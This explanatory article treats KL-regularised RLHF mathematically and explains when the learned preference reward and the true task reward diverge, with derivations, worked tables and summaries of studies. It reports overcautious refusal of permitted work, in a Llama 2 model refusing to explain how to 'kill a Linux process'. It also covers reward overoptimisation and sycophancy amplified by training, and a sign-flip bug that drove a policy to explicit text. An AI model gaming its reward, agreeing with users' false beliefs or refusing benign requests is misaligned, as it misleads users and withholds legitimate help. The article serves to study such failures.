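# When the preference reward and the task reward disagree in KL-regularised fine-tuning

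## The training objective and the two rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fine-tunes a language model on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare outputs, a second model learns from the comparisons to score outputs, and reinforcement learning then changes the first model so that its outputs score higher. The usual version, KL-regularised fine-tuning, subtracts from the score a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. The learned score, here called the preference reward, stands in for the task reward, which is what the developers want more, such as a correct answer or a usable summary. Training can raise the preference reward without raising the task reward.

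### Policies and preference labels

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) applies this definition to a language model. The situation is the prompt plus all the text generated so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary (about 32,000 tokens in the early LLaMA models), draws one, appends it and repeats. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole output, so the policy also defines a distribution over complete outputs, written π(y | x) for output y and prompt x.

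The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning. During training, the code uses it only to compute the probability that π_ref assigns to each new output.

A pairwise preference label records which of two outputs for the same prompt a judge chose. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that comparisons had an advantage over numerical ratings. They had asked labellers for ratings from 1 to 10 in an early version of the project, and the ratings drifted during training as the labellers got used to the changing outputs.

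### From comparisons to a score

The Bradley–Terry model turns such labels into numbers. It assumes that each output has a score r(x, y) and that the chance of a judge choosing one output over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that produces a single number, and its training minimises the average of

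loss = −log σ( r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected) )

over the labelled pairs. If the chosen output scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31; if it scores 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. Ziegler and colleagues had labellers pick the best of four outputs, not of two, and used a formula for four options that reduces to Bradley–Terry when there are only two.

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two outputs for the same prompt, so the labels determine the scores only up to an additive constant for each prompt. Scores of 2 and 1 fit a comparison as well as 102 and 101. Because the constant can differ between prompts, a score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another is no evidence that the first output is better. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, because for a given prompt it adds the same amount whatever the policy generates. It does shift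 reported averages, so researchers choose a zero point by convention. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted every reward model so that the starting policy scored 0 on average.

Doubling all the scores changes the predicted choice probabilities and halves the weight, relative to the scores, of any fixed penalty in the objective below.

### The objective and the KL penalty

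Training searches for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation E is an average over training prompts and over outputs drawn from the policy. The KL penalty is averaged over the same prompts and weighted by β. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point, and β = 0 removes the penalty. The exact maximiser, called the tilted policy, is obtained by multiplying the reference probabilities by exp(r/β) and normalising.

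For a single prompt the divergence is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) · log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

summed over all possible outputs y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible outputs, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. Training moves the policy to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats. If A has a preference reward of 1 and B has 0, the expected preference reward rises from 0.5 to 0.9. With β = 0.5, the KL penalty is 0.18, which is less than the 0.4 gain in reward, so the move improves the objective. With β = 2, the penalty is 0.74 and the move makes the objective worse. If A is the wrong answer and B the right one, the same move lowers task success from 50% to 10%, while every other number in the example stays the same.

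The sum weights each output by its probability under the trained policy, so the penalty is much smaller for narrowing the policy's range of outputs than for introducing new behaviour. Dropping B altogether gives a penalty of only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Raising an output's probability from 0.001 to 0.9 gives a penalty of about 5.9 nats, and giving any probability to an output that the reference policy never produces makes the penalty infinite.

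No one can compute this sum for a real language model, because the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with their length. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way to estimate it. The training code samples an output from the policy, subtracts each token's log-probability under the reference policy from its log-probability under the policy, and adds up the differences. For example, if a three-token output has log-probabilities of −0.2, −1.0 and −0.5 under the policy and −0.4, −2.1 and −0.4 under the reference policy, the totals are −1.7 and −2.9, and the estimate is 1.2 nats. An estimate from one output can be far off, or even negative, but the average over many outputs approaches the true divergence.

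This estimator is called K1. A common alternative, K3, replaces each token's difference with r − 1 − log r, where r here means the token's reference probability divided by its policy probability. K3 has the same average as K1, but it is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample.

The estimators K1 and K3 both average to the KL divergence, but the choice of estimator and where the code applies it affect training. The code can subtract the estimate from the reward, as Ziegler and colleagues did, or add it to the loss, as GRPO does. Shah and colleagues showed that, of the four combinations, only K1 in the reward gives an unbiased gradient of the divergence when the training outputs come from the current policy. K1 in the loss has an expected gradient of zero, so at any β it adds noise but no penalty on average. When Shah and colleagues fine-tuned two models of 7 and 8 billion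 parameters on mathematics problems, K1 in the loss made training unstable at several values of β, and K3 in the reward led to collapse. K3 in the loss was stable despite its biased gradient. Two runs that report the same β may therefore have different penalties, so it is safer to compare their measured divergence.

Researchers can measure the divergence without penalising it. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that researchers follow the divergence closely because a very large value can indicate a bug or a broken model. In a lecture for the accompanying course, Lambert shows a run of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 2 with β set to 0 and the divergence logged throughout.

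### The task reward

The task reward measures what the developers actually want from the policy. It may depend on whether an answer is correct, a program passes its tests, or a robot has put an object in the right place, or it may be an expert's considered verdict. Developers often cannot train on the task reward directly, but they can when a short program can check the result, as with many mathematics problems.

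The most common obstacle is the amount of human labour required. Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy on two million sampled outputs and collected at most 60,000 human labels for any reward model, so having people score every output would have taken more than thirty times the labour. Feedback can also be slow. When they gathered labels during training, the run had to pause whenever the labellers fell behind, and a robot's trial takes as long as the movement itself. Other goals are hard to specify. Chaudhari and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a funny reply. Nobody has a formula for humour that an optimiser could maximise, though people can say which of two jokes they prefer.

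The same costs limit research on the disagreement between the two rewards, since a study needs the task reward at many points of many runs. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a gold reward, a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then scored the resulting policies with the gold reward. This makes measurement cheap, but the gold reward is itself a learned model, and the errors of a smaller model imitating it may not resemble those of a model imitating people.

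### How task success can respond

Task success can change in several ways as training raises the preference reward. The figures below are invented, for a policy that starts at 50% task success and whose preference reward rises throughout.

| Task reward | Halfway | End | Best place to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises, but by less than the preference reward | 55% | 60% | The end |
| Stays flat | 50% | 50% | Anywhere; training gains nothing |
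| Rises, then falls | 60% | 55% | Halfway |
| Ends below its starting value | 45% | 35% | Before training |

Ordinary measurement error can make the task reward rise less than the preference reward. Gao and colleagues consider the case where the preference reward equals the task reward plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed, each extra point of preference reward brings on average Var(task) / (Var(task) + Var(noise)) points of task reward. This is half a point when the noise has the same variance as the task reward, and a quarter of a point when it has three times the variance. Comparing the two rises requires the rewards to share a scale, which is one reason for the conventions above. The curve is practically flat when the noise is very large, or when the remaining gains in preference reward come from something the task does not involve, such as a warmer tone in answers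 to arithmetic problems.

Noise of this kind can never make the curve fall, because the fraction is always positive. In their experiments, Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward rise and then fall, and they concluded that either the noise had a different distribution or the reward models had other kinds of error. A fall is therefore evidence that higher scores go with worse results among the outputs that training now favours, and not only that the reward model is imprecise.

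Overoptimisation is the stage of training when the preference reward still rises but the task reward falls. In the table, it covers the second half of the third run and all of the fourth.

Overoptimisation is easy to confuse with overfitting. A model overfits when it does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, so the gap is between two sets of data scored on the same measure. In overoptimisation, as Lambert explains, the policy gets better at earning the preference reward, and would do so on fresh prompts too. The gap is then between two measures, and more training prompts for the policy will not by themselves close it. The literature does not always keep the terms distinct. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the KL term as a means to "stabilize training and prevent overfitting". The two failures can also occur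 together. A reward model that has overfitted its preference labels gives wrong scores to new outputs, and a policy trained on those scores may then overoptimise.

### Origins of the method

Learning a reward from human comparisons became well known in 2017 through work on Atari games and simulated robots. Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to language models, using a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. They took the KL penalty from earlier work on text and music generation and used it to keep the outputs varied and the policy near the range of text on which the reward model was valid. In the style experiments, the penalty was also part of the task, because labellers judged only how happy or how vivid a continuation was and the penalty had to keep it coherent and on topic.

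When the model was fine-tuned with 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% of the time for vivid description. Without the KL penalty, a policy trained on an automatic sentiment score produced strings such as "easily easily easily!".

In the summarisation experiments, the best-trained policies mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and labellers preferred their summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labellers were checking for copying because it was a quick way to check for accuracy. If so, the preference labels already differed from the intended notion of quality before any optimisation.

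The clearest case of a working KL penalty paired with a reversed reward came from a coding error that flipped the reward's sign. Ziegler and colleagues explain that this alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. Their account is brief, but given the outcome, the first reversal probably applied to the whole training reward, including the penalty, and the second restored the penalty's original sign. On that reading, training maximised −E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), which pushed the preference reward as low as possible while the penalty kept the text close to natural language.

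The instructions told labellers to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative, so the policy soon produced nothing else, however innocent the opening. The text remained fluent because the KL formula contains only the probabilities of an output under two policies and does not depend on the reward's sign. The researchers were asleep during the run and found the fault only after it had finished.

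## Predicting whether task success will rise or fall

Whether moving away from the reference policy helps or harms the task depends on how the preference reward and the task reward covary across the policy's outputs. For the exact optimum of the training objective, a short formula gives the direction of the change in task success, which researchers can estimate by scoring a sample of outputs on both rewards.

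### The tilted policy

Let s = 1/β be the optimisation strength, so that a weak penalty means a large s. For a single prompt, the training objective is

J(π) = E_π[r] − (1/s) · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

and the tilted policy is

π_s(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(s · r(y)) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(s · r(y))

The normaliser Z(s) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms of the first formula gives s · r(y) = log( π_s(y) / π_ref(y) ) + log Z(s). Substituting this for r in the objective and collecting terms leaves

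J(π) = (1/s) · log Z(s) − (1/s) · KL(π ‖ π_s)

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is zero when π equals π_s and negative otherwise, so the tilted policy is the only maximiser. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) give this proof in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, which is about language models' tendency to agree with a user's false belief. They write β instead of s.

Dividing the probabilities of two outputs removes Z(s):

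π_s(y₁) / π_s(y₂) = ( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) · exp( s · ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) )

A one-point lead in preference reward multiplies the odds by 2.7 at s = 1 and by 20 at s = 3. This factor grows with s while the reference odds stay fixed, so a rare output with a high enough score eventually becomes more likely than a common one.

### The covariance identity

Let t(y) be the task reward, and let E_s, Var_s and Cov_s be the average, variance and covariance under π_s. The expected task reward is a fraction:

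E_s[t] = Σ π_ref(y) · t(y) · exp(s · r(y)) / Z(s)

Differentiating exp(s · r) with respect to s multiplies it by r. By the quotient rule,

dE_s[t]/ds = E_s[t · r] − E_s[t] · E_s[r] = Cov_s(t, r)

The covariance is positive when outputs with above-average preference reward tend to have above-average task reward, and negative when they tend to have below-average task reward. Expected task reward rises with s while the covariance is positive and falls while it is negative. The covariance is computed under the current tilted policy, not the reference policy, so its sign can change as s grows.

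Replacing t with r gives dE_s[r]/ds = Var_s(r), which is never negative. The tilted policy's expected preference reward therefore rises with s whether task success rises or falls, so a rising training score is not evidence that the policy is improving at the task.

If the task is simply pass or fail, the covariance has a more readable form. Let P be the current probability of success. Then

Cov_s(t, r) = P · (1 − P) · ( mean r of correct outputs − mean r of wrong outputs )

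with both means taken under π_s. Task success rises for as long as the correct outputs that the policy now produces score higher on average than the wrong ones.

The identity also extends the earlier result that independent, normally distributed noise can't make the task reward fall. If the noise is independent of the task reward under the reference policy, exp(s · r) splits into one factor for each, so the two remain independent under every tilted policy and the covariance equals Var_s(t), which can't be negative. The noise therefore doesn't have to be normally distributed. As long as its tail is light enough for Z(s) to be finite, the task reward at the exact optimum can fall only if the error depends on how good the output is.

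The derivation is not specific to text. In *Steered Not Stirred*, Sargood, Gallup and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of tilt to steer models that generate images and molecular structures.

### How fast the divergence grows

Averaging log( π_s / π_ref ) under the tilted policy gives its divergence from the reference policy:

KL(π_s ‖ π_ref) = s · E_s[r] − log Z(s)

The derivative of log Z(s) is E_s[r], which cancels part of the derivative of the first term. What remains is

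dKL/ds = s · Var_s(r)

The divergence therefore starts to grow slowly. For small s it is about s² · Var(r) / 2, while the change in task reward is about s · Cov(t, r), with both moments taken under the reference policy. Halving a small s halves the gain in task reward but cuts the divergence to a quarter. Dividing one rate by the other gives the change in task reward for each extra nat:

Cov_s(t, r) / ( s · Var_s(r) )

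Two runs with the same KL divergence can therefore be gaining or losing task success at very different rates.

### A worked example with four outputs

Suppose a prompt has four possible outputs. A and B are correct, C and D are wrong, and D is rare but has the highest preference reward.

| Output | Task reward | Preference reward | Probability at s = 0 | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
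| A | 1 | 1 | 30% | 58.1% | 60.6% | 41.8% |
| B | 1 | 0 | 30% | 21.4% | 8.2% | 2.1% |
| C | 0 | −1 | 38% | 10.0% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| D | 0 | 2 | 2% | 10.5% | 29.8% | 56.0% |

At s = 1, the multipliers for the four reference probabilities are 2.718, 1, 0.368 and 7.389. The products are 0.815, 0.300, 0.140 and 0.148, which sum to Z = 1.403. Dividing by Z gives the probabilities in the table, and A and B have a combined probability of 0.80. The expected preference reward is 0.692, so the divergence is 1 × 0.692 − ln 1.403 = 0.35 nats.

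| s | Task success | Mean preference reward, correct outputs | Mean preference reward, wrong outputs | Covariance | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.85 | 0.324 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.031 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 1.87 | −0.211 | 1.08 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.95 | 1.99 | −0.256 | 1.94 |

The expected preference reward rises throughout, from −0.04 to 0.69, 1.19 and 1.54. Task success peaks at 79.6% when s ≈ 1.09, where the covariance crosses zero and the divergence is 0.41 nats. Success drops below its starting value at about s = 2.4 and approaches zero as s grows.

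Early on, most of the gain comes from removing C, the common wrong answer with the lowest score. By s = 1, C's probability has fallen from 38% to 10%, so removing the rest would add little, while D's has grown from 2% to 10.5%. D is now the most common wrong output, so the mean preference reward of the wrong outputs climbs quickly and overtakes that of the correct outputs near s = 1.1. From then on, D gains probability faster than C loses it, so the combined probability of A and B falls.

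Without D, success no longer falls. If we divide D's 2% among the other three outputs in proportion to their probabilities, success starts at 61% and reaches 99.7% at s = 3, because the only wrong answer left has the lowest score.

The preference reward in this example would look accurate in a test on reference outputs. A random correct output scores higher than a random wrong one 95% of the time, because D makes up only 5% of the wrong outputs. At s = 3, D makes up 99.8% of the wrong outputs, and accuracy on the same test falls to about 0.2%.

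### The total change from the reference policy

The covariance identity gives the effect of a little more optimisation. To compare a tilted policy with the starting point, Shapira and colleagues prove a version for finite changes, their Theorem 1:

E_s[t] − E_0[t] = Cov_ref( t, exp(s · r) ) / Z(s)

Everything on the right-hand side is an average over the reference policy, so we can compute it without training a model. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) derived the same formula in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*.

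For a pass-or-fail task, let p₁ and p₀ be the reference probabilities of success and failure. Let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(s · r) over the correct and the wrong reference outputs. The formula becomes

P_s(success) − p₁ = p₁ · p₀ · (m₁ − m₀) / Z(s)

In the example at s = 3, m₁ is 10.54 and m₀ is 20.22, so success changes by 0.6 × 0.4 × (10.54 − 20.22) / 14.41 = −0.16, from 0.60 to 0.44. At s = 2, m₁ is 4.19 and m₀ is 2.86, so success is 0.09 higher than under the reference policy. But the covariance at s = 2 is already negative, so success would have been higher still at a slightly smaller s. An evaluation that compares only the first and last checkpoints would miss the decline from that higher value.

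When s is small, exp(s · r) is close to 1 + s · r, so the comparison reduces to one between the mean preference rewards of the two groups. In the example, these means are 0.50 and −0.85, which correctly predicts an early rise in success. Extending the initial slope of 0.324 linearly gives 92% success at s = 1, well above the true 80%, and an impossible 157% at s = 3.

For larger s, the highest scores in each group dominate m₁ and m₀. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which all answers that agree with the user score 1, and answers that correct the user score 0 apart from a few that score much higher. In this case, weak optimisation makes the model more sycophantic, but strong optimisation makes it less so. Rare high-scoring outputs can therefore raise task success as well as lower it. At very large s, the policy produces almost nothing but its highest-scoring output, so task success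 depends on the task reward of that output.

The product p₁ · p₀ is small when the reference policy almost always succeeds or almost always fails. Shapira and colleagues infer that a model confident in its own knowledge will hardly become more sycophantic. That holds only if s is moderate, because at large s, m₀ can become large enough to outweigh a small p₀. If D in the example were 200 times rarer, with a reference probability of 0.0001, it would still overtake A, but at about s = 8 instead of 2.7. The divergence at that point would be about 4.5 nats.

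### Averages over prompts

Training uses many prompts, each with its own tilted policy. The rate of change of average task success is the average of the per-prompt covariances, so average success can rise even when some prompts have a negative covariance.

Suppose every prompt has one correct and one wrong answer, each with a reference probability of 50%. The correct answer scores one point higher on 70% of the prompts, and the wrong answer scores one point higher on the other 30%. At s = 2, success is 88% on the first group and 12% on the second. Average success has risen from 50% to 65% and keeps rising with s, even though success on the second group has fallen sharply.

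Shapira and colleagues found this kind of split in real reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Shapira and colleagues then applied best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest preference reward. As n grew, the model agreed with the mistake more often on the prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less often on the others.

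This is good evidence that the sign of the score gap predicts the direction of change, with two reservations. The researchers had instructed the model to agree or to correct, so the scored answers were not ordinary samples from the reference policy. Best-of-n sampling also differs from reinforcement learning. The researchers compared the starting model with a version trained by PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and found the trained version more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. Counting prompts would have suggested the opposite, since the score gap favoured correction on most of them. The sizes of the gaps may explain this result, or PPO may have departed from the tilted policy.

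Scores are not comparable between prompts, so computing one covariance over pooled outputs from different prompts is a mistake. For example, if a reward model gives 5 to every answer on easy prompts and 1 to every answer on hard ones, its scores have a positive covariance with success in the pool, but optimising them leaves the policy unchanged. In ordinary fine-tuning, the policy does not influence which prompts occur. Differences between prompts would matter if optimisation could also change the prompts, and *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) applies the covariance rule to that case.

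### A published model with five outputs

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a similar exact calculation with five outputs and two preference rewards, called proxies A and B. The inputs are as follows.

| Output | Reference probability | Task reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
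| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The expected task reward starts at 0.3085. Proxy A scores the three common outputs almost correctly but greatly overrates the two rare ones, which together make up 4% of the reference distribution. Under the policy tilted by Proxy A, the expected task reward rises to about 0.666 and then falls to 0.398 at s = 20. Proxy B scores every output correctly or nearly correctly except a, the most common one, which gets the highest score despite being worthless for the task. Under the policy tilted by Proxy B, the expected task reward falls from the start.

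The two proxies already differ in their covariance under the reference policy, which is +0.103 for proxy A and −0.028 for proxy B. This initial covariance does not predict the later fall in task success under proxy A, where the covariance crosses zero near s = 6. As in the four-output example, an error on common outputs lowers task success immediately, while an error on rare outputs lowers it only after a period of real improvement.

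The peak comes later in Wahi's model mostly because its proxies lie between 0 and 1, while the best and worst outputs in the four-output example are three points apart. The scale of the scores changes the relative weight of a fixed penalty, so a value of s that is safe for one reward model can't be used for another without checking the spread of the scores.

Wahi also computed best-of-n sampling for the same inputs. Under proxy A, the task reward peaked at about 0.680 and then fell towards 0.100, the task reward of output e.

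### A bound on the loss from an imperfect reward

A different comparison is between training on the preference reward and training on the task reward itself at the same s. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove an upper bound on the difference in expected task reward between the two tilted policies:

loss ≤ W · s · SD(t) · √E_ref[ (r − t)² ]

Here SD(t) is the standard deviation of the task reward under the reference policy, and the square root is the typical size of the error in the preference reward. If both rewards lie between −B and B, then W is at most exp(2Bs). W is also at most 1 divided by the smallest probability of any output under the reference policy.

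For any fixed s, the loss shrinks to zero as the error does. The bound grows with s, at first proportionally and then potentially much faster because of W. This agrees with the common observation that reward errors do more harm when the penalty is weaker.

However, the bound is too loose to be a useful numerical estimate. In the four-output example at s = 1, SD(t) is 0.49, the typical error is 0.87 and W is at most 50, so the bound is about 21 on a task reward that can't exceed 1. The actual loss is 0.008, because a policy tilted by the task reward reaches 80.3% success and the policy tilted by the preference reward reaches 79.5%. The first policy does so with a divergence of only 0.09 nats, compared with 0.35 for the second. At s = 3 the actual loss is 0.53. For a language model the bound would be even looser, since the smallest probability of a long output is tiny.

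The proof of the bound needs only bounded rewards, but Monteiro Paes and colleagues list unbiased error as an assumption of their analysis of imperfect rewards. This means that if many reward models were trained in the same way, their average score for an output would approach its task reward. Under this assumption, they show that the policy tilted by the average of n independent reward models approaches the ideal result, with a loss that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They leave systematic bias to future work, which limits the result considerably, because if shared habits among the labellers lead every reward model to overrate D, the average overrates it too.

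Wahi uses the KL divergence to bound the change in the gap, which is the expected preference reward minus the expected task reward. If the error r − t has a range of width M, the gap changes by at most M · √(KL/2) between the reference policy and any other policy. In the four-output example, M is 3. At s = 3, the bound is 2.96 and the gap grows by 1.74. This bound is much tighter, and it applies to any policy whose divergence researchers can measure, tilted or not. But the task reward can rise while the gap grows, so the bound doesn't predict whether the task reward will rise or fall.

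### Estimates from samples and real training

One can estimate the effect of optimisation before training by drawing outputs from the reference policy, scoring each on both rewards, and weighting each by exp(s · r). The weighted average of the task rewards estimates E_s[t]. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested this kind of estimator on the gain in the training reward. The estimate usually stabilised with fewer than a thousand samples per prompt, but it needed more at large s, where a few high-scoring outputs have most of the weight.

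An estimate that has settled can still be wrong about task success, because it gives no weight to outputs missing from the sample. In the four-output example, a sample of 100 outputs has a 13% chance of not containing D, and the estimate would then show success rising towards 100%. If D had a probability of 0.0001, a sample of 1,000 outputs would not contain it 90% of the time.

The prediction also applies to the exact optimum, which real training only approximates. Monteiro Paes and colleagues fine-tuned Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, to give safe answers, using the reinforcement-learning algorithms PPO and GRPO. Within a divergence of about 9 nats, the largest possible gain in preference reward was 2.76. Best-of-n sampling reached 2.72. After a search over training settings, the best GRPO run reached 2.12 and the best PPO run 2.08. Both algorithms also fell short on a summarisation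 task with a smaller model.

A policy with less preference reward than the tilted policy at the same divergence has also changed in other ways, and the covariance identity does not describe how those changes affect task success. Checkpoints from a run with a fixed β are also not necessarily tilted policies for smaller values of s. Finally, the derivation treats each prompt separately, but a neural network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a habit learned on one prompt can change the answers to others.

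These departures can make task success higher or lower than predicted. Reinforcement learning reinforces only outputs that it samples, so a run may end before it samples a rare output like D, and task success may then fall less than predicted. Or the policy may learn a feature of D, such as a confident tone, from other outputs that share it, and task success may then fall sooner than predicted.

The covariance is still useful during such a run. A small further tilt towards the preference reward changes any policy's expected task reward at the rate Cov(t, r), computed under that policy. Researchers can estimate this covariance from fresh outputs of the current checkpoint, which will include D once the policy produces it regularly.

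## Testing the preference reward before training

Since the covariance between the two rewards determines whether optimisation helps, developers can test a reward model before training by looking for cases where it disagrees with the task reward. The two may disagree because raters favour something other than task success, because their labels don't cover the task, or because the reward model misjudges outputs so rare that no one labelled them. The usual test, accuracy on held-out preference labels, can miss all three problems.

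### Raters who favour something else

Ziegler and colleagues' labellers apparently rewarded copying because it was easy to check. Shapira and colleagues analyse a different bias, in which raters favour answers that agree with a user's false belief. They use the mixed-pair bias statistic to trace this bias from the raters' choices to the scores.

A mixed pair consists of one answer that agrees with the false belief, y₁, and one that corrects it, y₀. Both come from the reference policy. Let P be the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₀. The statistic is the average log-odds over all mixed pairs:

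B = E[ log( P / (1 − P) ) ]

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference between the two answers' scores. If raters' choices fit that model, a reward model with unlimited data and capacity learns to score the agreeing answer higher than the correcting one by an average of B. For example, if raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in every mixed pair, B is log 1.5, or about 0.41. If B is positive, weak optimisation makes the policy agree with the mistake more often.

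B can be negative even when raters choose the agreeing answer in most mixed pairs. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers beat any correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so poor that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose the agreeing answer in 54% of mixed pairs, but B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09 because the poor answers lose by such a large margin. The negative B predicts the direction of change only for very weak optimisation. Exponential weighting soon makes the poor answers' contribution negligible, and above about s = 0.1 the tilted policy agrees with the mistake more often than the reference policy does.

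Real choices may not fit the Bradley–Terry model, and the mean gap in the best-fitting scores can then have the opposite sign to B. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with four answers where B is 0.32 but the mean gap is −0.07. They also prove that the mean gap is at least B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)) if the true and fitted probabilities on mixed pairs all lie between δ and 1 − δ and differ by ε on average. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, any B above about 0.22 guarantees a positive mean gap.

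Estimating B directly takes many judgements of the same pair, because a single label gives an estimated probability of 0 or 1 and therefore infinite log-odds. Measuring the gap in a finished reward model's scores is easier. Shapira and colleagues measured it in the work described earlier, and found that agreement had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Some prompts suggested a wrong answer, and others challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?". The gap favoured agreement slightly more often on the challenges. The three reward models had about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters and gave similar results, so a larger reward model did not remove the problem.

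The best-of-n check was a fairly demanding test of these gaps because the researchers sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap in one model's answers, then ran best-of-n sampling on a different model. The sign still predicted the direction of change.

The cause of the gaps is less certain. Shapira and colleagues did not measure the raters behind these reward models, and the instruction to support the user may have produced a more encouraging style that itself earns a higher reward. They cite earlier work in which people preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after the analysis controlled for truthfulness. They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the prompt's writer also labels the answers, since that person may share the misconception. We can predict the direction of change without knowing the cause, but the cause matters for deciding whether new raters would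 help.

### Labels that never mention the task

Raters can also follow their instructions perfectly and still provide no information about the task. If they are told to compare answers only for tone, their labels don't distinguish a correct program from a broken one. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) call the wider problem objective mismatch, in which developers assume that a rising reward will improve results on evaluations not used to train the reward model. They warn that reinforcement learning can reduce performance on tasks missing from the preference data.

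One might expect optimisation for tone to leave correctness unchanged. It does so only if tone and correctness are unrelated among the policy's outputs. Suppose the preference reward is 1 for a warm answer and 0 for a blunt one, and the reference policy produces these four kinds:

| | Correct | Wrong | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Blunt | 30% | 10% | 75% |

At s = 2, the tilted policy gives a warm answer 92% of the time, and success falls from 60% overall to 52%. This happens even though no rater preferred a wrong answer to a correct one of the same tone, and the reward model could match every label. If the warm answers had been correct more often than the others, the same labels would have raised success.

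The direction depends on how tone and correctness are correlated in the reference policy's outputs, so finding it requires labels of task success, not more labels of the same kind.

Lambert and Calandra wrote a position paper, so their evidence consists of examples and related literature. Their clearest example is a Llama 2 chat model that refused to explain how to "kill a Linux process", a routine request to stop a program. Training for harmlessness had apparently taught it to avoid requests that only sounded violent. The example fits their argument, but without a controlled comparison we can't separate the effect of missing labels from that of badly chosen ones.

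### Errors on outputs too rare to label

A reward model can also score nearly all of the reference policy's outputs correctly and still be dangerous to optimise. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, isolate this problem in a simple model. Good outputs have a task reward of 0 and a preference reward of 0. Bad outputs have a task reward of −1, but the reward model gives them a preference reward of +γ. The reference policy produces a bad output with probability ε.

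The error is zero on good outputs and 1 + γ on bad ones, so the mean squared error under the reference policy is

MSE = ε · (1 + γ)²

Tilting multiplies the odds of a bad output by exp(s · γ). The policy is half bad when these odds reach 1, at

s = log( (1 − ε) / ε ) / γ

With 1% bad outputs and γ = 1, the mean squared error is only 0.04, but half of the policy's outputs are bad at s = log 99 ≈ 4.6.

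| s | Share of bad outputs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 6.9% |
| 3 | 16.9% |
| 4 | 35.5% |
| 4.6 | 50% |
| 6 | 80% |

Success falls from the start because the bad outputs score higher than the good ones, but at s = 1 it has fallen by less than two percentage points. When half the outputs are bad, the new policy's divergence from the reference policy is 1.6 nats. The mean squared error is then 2 on the new policy's outputs, compared with 0.04 on the reference policy's, although no output's score has changed.

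A large reduction in the average error allows only a modest increase in optimisation strength. If bad outputs were ten times rarer, the mean squared error would fall to 0.004, but the half-bad point would rise only from 4.6 to 6.9. This is because the error is proportional to ε, while the safe optimisation strength grows only as log(1/ε).

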